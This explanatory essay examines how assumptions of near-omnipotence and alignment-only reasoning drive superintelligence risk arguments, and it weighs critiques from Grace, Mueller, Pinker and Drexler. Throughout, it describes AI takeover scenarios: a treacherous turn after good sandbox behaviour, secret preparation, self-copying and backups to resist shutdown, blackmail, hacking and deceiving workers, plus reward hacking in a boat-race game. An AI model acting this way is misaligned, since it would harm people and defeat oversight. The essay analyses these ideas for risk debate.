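# How assumptions about AI capability and deployment shape conclusions about superintelligence risk

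## The standard argument and the assumptions inside it

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The worry that people could lose control of one is about as old as computing. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) quotes Alan Turing as expecting machines to take control at some stage. The concern is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This overlaps with disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, which could happen without anyone dying.

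The best-known versions of the case are in two books: *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president.

Arguments of this kind often include two assumptions. The near-omnipotence assumption is that a superintelligence could achieve almost any physically possible goal, whatever humans did to stop it. The alignment-only assumption is that whether the outcome is good or catastrophic depends only on whether advanced AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers or users intend. People who accept both assumptions will tend to see catastrophe as nearly inevitable unless researchers solve alignment, but doubting either one can lead to a very different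 conclusion, even for someone who accepts most of the remaining argument.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's conclusion is fairly guarded. *Nick Bostrom's “Superintelligence”*, an argument map of the book, states it as two claims, that an explosion in machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of such an explosion.

The standard argument starts with a machine about as good as people at designing AI. Several technical routes lead to such a machine, so the failure of one would not rule it out. Once the machine exists, it can do the research that produces a better system, which can then do better research. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good called its result an "intelligence explosion". How explosive it would be depends on how much ability each round of research adds, which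 Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the key issue. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add a second reason to expect rapid progress. If the software for general intelligence arrives after years of falling hardware prices, there will be enough cheap computing power to run a huge number of copies of the system at once. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, and Bostrom thought a fast one more likely than a slow one.

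*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes two theses about what such a system would want. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a superb planner could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, if there are any. The thesis is about what is possible and leaves open which goals a real system would have, though Bostrom thought it probably easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

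The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest goal could use a lot of resources. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

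The strength of this motive depends partly on how powerful the system is, so the argument's claim about what a system would want already assumes something about what it can do. Bostrom's argument for an unlimited desire for resources concerns a singleton, here a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition. An agent that cannot expand easily may not find expansion worthwhile. Bostrom wrote that when other powerful agents might exist, strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understood. The machine that counts digits of pi would attack people only if it expected to get more digits by destroying them than by continuing to cooperate.

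Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the six "superpowers" he describes as means of taking over: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. With enough superpowers, it would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. In Bostrom's sketch of a takeover, researchers build an early system that becomes the main source of its own improvement. It then prepares in secret while seeming friendly, and finally acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

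*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book extract, describes how people could fail to notice the danger in time. In its scenario, years of experience have taught everyone that smarter AI is safer AI. Driverless vehicles crash less as they improve, and people who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. A project then tests a general system in a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment, sees excellent behaviour and releases it. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn, in which a system that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong. The system need not have planned this from the start. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may give good service for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

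Developers could limit what a superintelligence is able to do, for example by confining it, or they could shape what it wants. Bostrom considers limits unreliable because the system would see options its keepers have missed, so he thinks developers can rely only on its values.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a much firmer conclusion, and they put more weight on how companies now make AI. Developers automatically adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the book compares this to growing a plant, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Good scores in training do not reveal which internal drives produced them. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, and produced people who like sweetness and who, once they had the technology,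 invented sucralose, a sweetener with no energy. On this view, an AI trained to please people could similarly end up pursuing something far removed from human welfare.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's own position, takes the argument in order:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and AI that matches people across the board will probably lead quickly to superintelligence.
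2. A system that can finish long and difficult projects will behave as if it has goals, because finishing them takes persistence in the face of obstacles. The chess program Stockfish already does this on a small scale: block its plan and it finds another.
3. The goals will very likely be wrong. Developers would have to choose a safe goal (outer alignment) and also get that goal into the system at all (inner alignment). MIRI regards both problems as unsolved and the second as more basic.
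4. A superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent this, by halting development worldwide.

The third step depends on a claim about testing. Engineers normally get things working by failing and trying again. But MIRI argues that good behaviour from a system with no real chance of taking over is poor evidence of how a system would behave if it had one, because the two situations differ. Humanity also could not recover from failing the first real test.

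In the fourth step, MIRI describes several ways a superintelligence could kill people without malice. It could take the matter and energy that people live on. It could remove humans as potential rivals, since they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or its industry could grow so fast that waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI thinks people could not survive by being useful trading partners, and points to what happened to horses after the car. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term.

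### What the steps assume about the world

Both arguments assume that AI can become far more capable than humans, but they don't require its capability to be unlimited. MIRI argues this is possible because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, adding hardware is easier than evolving a larger skull, and AI went in about a year from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best.

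They differ more on how fast they need AI progress to be. A fast takeoff gives other people little time to respond and makes it more likely that one project gets far ahead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that very fast change would plausibly give someone a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if it took the world by surprise. Without such rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Speed depends on bottlenecks, which are inputs such as computing power, experiments or real-world data that limit progress even when other inputs are plentiful.

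The standard argument also assumes that intelligence can be converted into power. A system's power is its control over events, which depends on its capability, or what it can do in itself, and also on access, resources and other actors. In the argument map, Bostrom's premise takes a very strong form, in which an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will at some point make the better moves.

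In both takeover stories, a single agent wins. That agent could be many copies of one AI. AI Frontiers reports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that an AI can copy itself almost instantly, with every copy working toward the same goal. The outcome depends on whether the copies stay united and whether rival systems of similar strength exist to oppose them.

The standard argument also depends on the system having access to the outside world. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, with whatever access and authority its operators give it. This includes internal deployment, which is use inside the developing company before or without public release. An isolated system has few options, but MIRI replies that nobody would pay for one, because companies build AI to change the world and connect it accordingly. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that even successful confinement only delays the problem, because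 less careful teams will soon catch up. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, governments and daily life, affects how much a system could reach once it was out of confinement.

The assumption about institutions is that they respond too late or too weakly. Bostrom supports it with a story about vested interests and reassuring safety records, and MIRI with the growing cost of switching off AI services that the economy depends on. But MIRI also wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier development and thinks this could work, so by its own account people could still prove the forecast of institutional failure wrong. The 90% figure is explicitly for a world that does not act.

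The last claim is that alignment alone decides the outcome. It implies both that a misaligned superintelligence brings catastrophe and that an aligned one brings safety. Both books' arguments for catastrophe need something close to the first part, but neither depends on the second. The first part follows fairly directly from near-omnipotence, since if no lock, law or rival can restrain a system, the outcome depends only on its goals. The second part is a separate claim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a danger in its own right, alongside takeover by misaligned AI.

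### Why the assumptions change the numbers

An invented example shows how much assumptions about a superintelligence's power can change the estimated risk. Suppose the route to catastrophe has six steps, and someone gives each an 80% chance, provided that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The last three steps depend on how powerful the superintelligence is. If the person comes to believe it would be nearly omnipotent, those steps become certain and the total rises to about 51%, even though the person's views on when superintelligence will arrive and what goals it will have are unchanged. If the person instead decides that access controls, rivals and governments each have a 50% chance of stopping it, the total falls to about 6%.

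| Step, given the ones above it | First estimate | Near-omnipotence | Stronger resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It pursues long-range goals | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those goals conflict with human survival or control | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It gains the access and resources to act on them | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Institutions and rival systems fail to stop it | 80% | 100% | 50% |
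| The loss is permanent | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| All six | 26% | 51% | 6% |

Each step's probability must be estimated given the ones above it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one system gains a huge lead, and that defences fail 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it does not. Defences then fail half the time overall. The chance of a huge lead followed by failed defences is 50% of 90%, or 45%. Multiplying the 50% chance of a lead by the overall failure rate would wrongly give 25%. People who make this mistake across many steps can reach a misleadingly low number. Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI avoids it because Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the previous ones, as Thorstad notes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. A chain also covers only the routes to disaster that fit its steps, and any other route adds to the total risk.

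### Why proponents think a large gap is enough

Proponents argue that the system needs only to be much stronger than whatever people can put in its way, and few would accept the label "omnipotence". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* also treats such an advantage as relative to the opposition, noting that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* starts from "STEM-level" AI, roughly AI that can reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, and considers what such systems would do given the opportunity.

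MIRI describes a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI argues that they would beat everyone else for the same reason a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. It grants that physical tests would slow them down, but expects them to rely on many simulations and few trials, as designers of space probes do. They would also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which work and multiply quickly. And they could prepare many attacks at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

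Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a takeover by an even less capable AI. According to AI Frontiers, the AI in their book's fictional scenario is akin to a "moderately genius human" and wins through copying, speed and coordination. Such an AI could start with ordinary means like paying people, blackmailing them or breaking into computers.

An AI could also exploit conflicts between humans. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a case of a few hundred men defeating millions. Others objected that the conquests had depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge.

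If this is right, dropping the assumption of literal omnipotence weakens the argument only slightly. Lowering the three power steps from 100% to 95% each reduces the total from 51% to about 44%. But a gap depends on both sides, so the 95% is as much an estimate of the defenders, and any AI systems working for them, as of the attacker.

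## Philosophical arguments about whether greater intelligence brings near-unlimited power

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the dispute about how powerful one would be rests mostly on argument. One approach is to look for things that no amount of intelligence could do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observed that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They considered an extreme case, a mind bound by the laws of physics but with as much cognitive ability, memory and computing power as anyone cares to imagine. Any limit on such a mind would also apply to weaker ones.

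### Limits on prediction

In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until they change the outcome completely. Measurement errors grow the same way, so better measurement helps much less than one might expect.

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and a forecaster finds a way to measure the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely. The error then takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or twenty days, to grow back to its original starting size, so the forecast stays useful for about twenty more days. A millionfold improvement adds about forty. In general, if errors double every T days, measuring k times more precisely adds T × log₂ k days. In the real atmosphere, greater precision adds less time than this, because small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives two weeks as the limit for weather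 forecasts.

AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives an example with simpler physics. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one as large as the disks. Nobody can launch a ball with an error smaller than an atom, and quantum mechanics guarantees some error. Even a thousandfold improvement in aim would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

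These results set firm limits on some abilities. Their importance for AI risk depends on how many useful skills have a low limit and how close people already are to it. AI Impacts notes on its wiki that humans, perhaps with help from narrow AI, might not be at much of a disadvantage if they are near the limit on many skills, but should expect a serious disadvantage if they are far below it on many important ones.

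### Which plans need long forecasts

A commenter on the copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* at LessWrong, an online forum, pointed out that an AI could fall short of omniscience and still be far more capable than people. The commenter added that a capable system given a problem would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another commenter, under the forum's copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, said that control usually works this way in real life, since sensible people avoid situations where they would have to perform like a genius.

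The effect of chaos therefore depends on the type of plan. Swinging an election six years from now by introducing two strangers at a party tonight would require a forecast that chaos almost certainly rules out. But someone who ran thousands of small campaigns, measured which ones worked and dropped the rest would only need to see a few days ahead, because they could correct course along the way, as drivers do in traffic. Some harmful actions need very little foresight about individuals. For example, stolen software can run on any servers that will hold it, and a contagious disease spreads regardless of who meets whom. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but concludes that they would not prevent a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

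That seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks chaos settles the matter, but steering takes time and continued access, and a defender might notice any correction. This is a particular problem for the takeover stories in the standard argument, because the system prepares in secret and then has to win once it acts openly. It would need to foresee how governments, companies and other AI systems would react to something that had never happened before. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would prepare many attacks and need only one to succeed. This helps if the attacks would fail for different reasons, but much less if one early failure would alert everyone.

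Physics also constrains what a superintelligence could build. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence very likely wouldn't overturn known physical laws, so even its superior inventions might look familiar. But those laws allow large differences in power, such as the difference between medieval and modern armies. These limits rule out literal omnipotence, but the near-omnipotence assumption concerns only physically possible goals, so anyone who doubts it needs other reasons.

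### Individual skill and the power of societies

Grace (2022) offered several arguments against the step from "smarter than any person" to "able to overpower humanity" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a much lower bar than Heninger and Johnson's.

Grace disputes the history behind the common argument that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something even more intelligent would dominate humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from living among institutions that let millions of people coordinate.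 On this view, an AI twice as smart as anyone else would get a larger share of the technology everyone else can buy, rather than technology twice as good.

Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She argues that even if a society of that size can make a new weapon, people shouldn't expect an entity slightly smarter than one person to make a better one.

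The example also shows how quickly the argument weakens as AI systems multiply. If the project took three years, it used about 300,000 person-years of work. One mind running at ten thousand times human speed, the figure MIRI uses, would need thirty years to do that much work. A thousand copies would need eleven days. That is far too short, because much of the real work was building and running factories, which faster thinking does little to speed up. But the time needed depends on the number of copies and on how much of the job is thinking. Grace similarly says that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

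She also allows for exceptions in fields where achievement depends on the few best people. If no individual mathematician can solve problems above a certain difficulty, society can't either, and the first AI to surpass the best mathematician also surpasses all of them together.

Even a very capable AI system may not be in a position to use its abilities. A person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or let them vote, and people might grant AI systems little of this. If an AI's earnings go to its owner, the AI doesn't get richer by working. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating, so this line of argument doesn't clearly favour humans overall. But anyone who argues that an AI system would become very powerful still has to show how it would first get into a position to use its abilities.

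The humans competing with AI would also become more capable as their tools improved. Grace points out that an AI artist of late 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human of 2022 with AI art tools. AI should therefore be compared with people who have the best tools of the time. She thinks AI agents would keep an edge in fast-moving situations, where using a tool takes time, but perhaps have little edge in large, slow projects such as scientific research. This assumes that useful tools can exist without being agents themselves, which she admits may be false.

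The room for improvement also differs from task to task. No machine can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and forks can hardly be improved. But in a contest, even a slight advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome. If both sides have AI, though, the results may hardly change, as when brilliant prosecutors face equally brilliant defence lawyers. Grace guesses that there is generally a lot of room above human level, but regards the question as open.

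Grace's evidence that intelligence doesn't reliably win is more mixed. She points out that elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One objection is that humans are too alike for such comparisons to mean much. Grace replies that the best and worst chess players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random play, so the human range is wide compared with the range below it. But the worry about superintelligence concerns the range above human ability, and income differences among people can't show how large that is.

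Defenders of the standard argument reply that an ordinary clever mind that ran a thousand times faster and never got bored would already be formidable, even without deeper insight. They also point to ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, as evidence that powerful technologies are possible and that people lack them mainly because nobody has worked out how to design them. Both replies have some merit, and both depend on quantities that Grace's essay does not settle, such as how many experiments it takes to turn a design into a working machine.

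The resources and effort that takeover requires also affect whether an agent would be motivated to try it. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but she doesn't attempt it because it is "super duper duper expensive and hard". The standard argument works only if takeover is so much easier for an AI that an option nearly every human would laugh at becomes the best available. It would be easy for a system close to omnipotent, so here too the assumption about power supports the prediction about behaviour.

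### Why misaligned corporations haven't taken over

Grace's best-known objection is that the argument "proves too much about corporations". She substitutes "corporation" for "AI system" throughout the basic case for AI catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals humanity would want, and a firm that cared only about revenue could be useful for years before it had enough influence to do serious harm. Corporations can do far more than any individual, and they accumulate money and power. If the reasoning were sound as it stands, people should expect corporations to end the world. Grace says corporations do cause real problems, but people generally don't see those problems as a threat to humanity's existence.

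The obvious response is that corporations differ from superintelligent AI. They consist of people, who can refuse orders or leak documents and who would die in any plan to kill everyone. Corporations may also be too muddled to pursue one goal consistently, or not smart enough. Grace anticipates this response and answers that the argument for AI risk should then include these differences, because being "superhuman, goal-directed and imperfectly aligned" isn't sufficient for disaster, since corporations arguably fit that description.

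Some defenders readily accept this. They say that hiring more employees doesn't turn a company into a superintelligence, and that if it did, everyone would have good reason to care about the company's goals. The comparison has much less force against MIRI's picture, which already includes what companies lack, namely enormous speed and copies that all share the same goals. It works better against arguments that start from a moderately superhuman system and assume the rest will follow in time. It also draws attention to the copies' unity, because a thousand copies that behaved like a thousand employees would be much easier to control than a thousand that acted as one.

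Grace ended by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She also described several of her hopeful scenarios as temporary. In one, AI systems lack the rights and positions they would need to gain power quickly, but might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

### Whether people could switch it off

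Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, went further in a paper published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in late 2025. Mueller argued that the idea of an all-powerful AI rests on unwarranted assumptions about general intelligence, autonomy and physical power. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the research, Mueller found that computer scientists disagreed about what artificial general intelligence is. Some required it to match human intelligence, while others allowed it to exceed that level. On autonomy, Mueller argued that people always direct or train AI toward a goal, and that apparent disobedience comes from inconsistent instructions. In one boat-racing video game, an AI learned to circle the course collecting points instead of finishing the race because the scoring rewarded it for doing so, a fault that programmers can fix. On physical power, Mueller argued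 that a data centre would need robots to act for it and people to keep it supplied with electricity and equipment, and that physics limits how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

The complaint about definitions is fair, but a system that could break into any bank would be dangerous whether or not anyone called it generally intelligent. The summary also says that fast calculation doesn't make AI capable of complex problem-solving, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The autonomy argument has a more serious weakness, because the standard argument for superintelligence risk requires only a system that chooses harmful means to a goal somebody gave it, not one that invents its own purposes. The boat likewise chose unintended means to a goal it was given, and it was harmless because the programmers could stop the program and change the scoring.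 The disagreement is therefore about whether they could still do so with a much more capable system.

Mueller's physical argument is the strongest of the three because it is based on specific things an AI would need and doesn't have, and it applies however intelligent the AI is.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed several objections from the popular debate, including a similar one that they call the checkpoints argument. It holds that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, because people would first have to build it, then give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues found versions of this argument in the work of the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about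 a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one", and of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Schmidt later expressed more concern, mainly about malicious use. Blake Richards and co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that an AI dependent on people for chips and energy would want to preserve them, much as people want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

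Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are unpromising, because relying on them means underestimating what it could do. They use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they take to cover planning, persuasion and manipulation. They argue that such a system could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion, and hack into weapons facilities that nobody had given it access to. It could also store backups in many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They consider the checkpoint before its creation more promising, though they doubt that developers would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

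This reply partly assumes near-omnipotence. The definition compares a superintelligence with humans, but the conclusions are about what it would achieve against particular obstacles. A system better than every human hacker might still find no way into a computer with no outside connection. Nor would being better than every trader guarantee unlimited profits, since other traders respond and there are only so many pricing mistakes to exploit. In each case, Swoboda and colleagues describe a contest and expect the superintelligence to win. They say almost nothing about defenders who have strong AI of their own.

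Other parts of the reply assume much less capability. Copying software to several places takes only ordinary ability, network access and somewhere to run it. Becoming entangled with banks and power grids doesn't require exceptional intelligence either, because people might bring that about themselves by relying on a useful service. The checkpoints argument concludes that humans can prevent catastrophe, and to cast doubt on that, Swoboda and colleagues need only show that the later checkpoints might fail. Their stronger claim, that a complete shutdown would be nearly impossible, does depend on something like near-omnipotence.

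Trading profits only partly resolve the point about resources. An AI could use them to pay people to build chips and run power stations, but it would still depend on those people. It could deceive them about what they were working for, so its need for their cooperation might not protect them for long. Killing them would still be a mistake for the AI until machines could do their jobs. How long that would take depends on factories and robots, and can't be worked out from the definition of superintelligence.

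### Smarter at everything, or just more capable?

Pinker returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. He first argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans to clever humans to AI, and finally to an omniscient machine. Pinker sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

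Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case does not require greater intelligence to bring near-unlimited power. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling reason to expect this to happen just below the human level.

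Alexander also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

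The two had disagreed about this before. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes 2022 email exchanges in which he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and several others were more impressed by its blunders. One of the blunders, Alexander recalls, was failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get past such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

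The record clearly supports Alexander's view that AI would keep getting broadly better, but it is weaker evidence about how much power greater intelligence brings. A general factor shows that skills tend to rise together, but some of them could still have low ceilings. Most of Alexander's examples also come from areas where Pinker's point about observation matters least, such as proving theorems and writing sonnets, which require no experiments. Grace singled out mathematics as a field where beating the best person means beating everyone. Political forecasting is a better test because it depends on facts about the world, but outdoing human forecasters falls far short of predicting events indefinitely far ahead.

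Pinker attributed to his opponents a belief in perfect omniscience that Alexander's argument doesn't use. Pinker's second point, that a superintelligence would have to learn about the world by observing and experimenting, still stands without that belief. This would slow the superintelligence down, but neither Pinker nor Alexander has estimated by how much.

Pinker (2026) replied at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a scenario, co-written by Alexander, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) awarded Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and "not an elixir". Robbins also noticed that the two agree on a lot, since both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. The philosopher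 Tim Crane holds a position close to Pinker's. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he called the idea of intelligence problematic and said that AI makers tend to think of it too narrowly.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is going from claims about how quickly it will get there and how large the effects will be. Alexander's evidence is mostly about direction. Near-omnipotence is a claim about scale, so someone can agree with Alexander on every point above and still reject it.

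### Predicting a machine nobody knows how to build

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, argues that the prospect of AI becoming smarter than people is purely speculative and that there is no rational basis for concern about it. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes her argument from a video. She says that scenarios of doom assume AI will surpass human intelligence, and that the usual reason for expecting this soon is recursive self-improvement. But she argues that nobody can specify the operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than humans, because anyone who could would already have built it.

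Häggström, a researcher at the same institute, answers that this reasoning would apply to every technology that doesn't exist yet, not just AI. If it were sound, economists couldn't forecast growth, since they expect most of it to come from new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's standard, Häggström says, Rutherford was right to be dismissive, and the 1939 letter in which Einstein and Szilard warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis.

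This seems decisive against the conclusion as Hattiangadi states it. Her premise also has a more direct problem. Developers already build systems whose inner operations they can't specify, because training produces those operations. They produced good translation programs without knowing how to write them line by line, so their inability to describe a superintelligence in advance is weak evidence that they won't make one. That inability is still a good reason to be very uncertain about dates, and Hattiangadi was attacking a specific forecast, that AI would probably become smarter than people by 2030.

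Häggström also makes MIRI's point that people might not get a second try after building a misaligned superintelligence. This part of the reply goes beyond defending foresight. It assumes the superintelligence would be too powerful to contain, since people can recover from a failure they can contain. The nuclear example doesn't support that assumption. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but turning the idea into a weapon took almost twelve years and the work of a hundred thousand people in the Manhattan Project.

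## Arguments about how AI would be deployed: tools or agents, one system or many, fast or slow adoption

In the standard argument, one agent makes long-range plans and carries them out. AI companies could instead sell systems that do a single job and then stop, and firms and governments might take decades to give any AI much authority. These are claims about deployment, so they could be true even if AI became as capable as MIRI expects.

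### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known alternative to the single-agent view. Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence typically assume something like the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He started instead from how people produce AI and what they use it for.

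In a talk the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argued that AI systems perform tasks, and that the research and development that produces them is itself a collection of tasks. As AI systems took over more of those tasks, the technology would improve faster. Eventually there would be a service for almost anything people want done, including developing new services. The whole collection would be generally intelligent, though no single program in it would have to be.

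*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service could translate far better than any human and still only take a document, use a set amount of computing power, return the translation and stop. It would have no project long enough for hoarding servers or resisting shutdown to be useful.

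Drexler accepts that agents are possible, calling them "a class of service-providing products", but denies that progress depends on them. He also does not predict slow progress. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes automated research leading to an intelligence explosion before anyone has built a single general agent. In Drexler's model, developers use many tools to build better tools, possibly as quickly as the agent in the standard argument improves itself.

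But agents could sell well even if they are unnecessary. Someone who wants more money would pay a lot for a system that could earn it by any means that worked, with almost no supervision, which a catalogue of bounded services doesn't offer. In software, customers already want more than single answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from chatbots that produced short snippets of code to agents that write and edit entire files. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thought that services might be safer and easier to control, but that malicious people could still misuse them.

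Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Both judgments seem right. Many people use a language model as a service, asking for one task and getting one result. But the model is much more general than a translation service, and a customer can turn it into an agent by giving it a long task and the tools to carry it out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* builds on work that calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Even if that is correct, a system doesn't need motives of its own to do harm, which is also the reply to Mueller's argument about autonomy.

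### How capability reaches the world

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They present this as the median outcome and don't claim that AI progress will stop.

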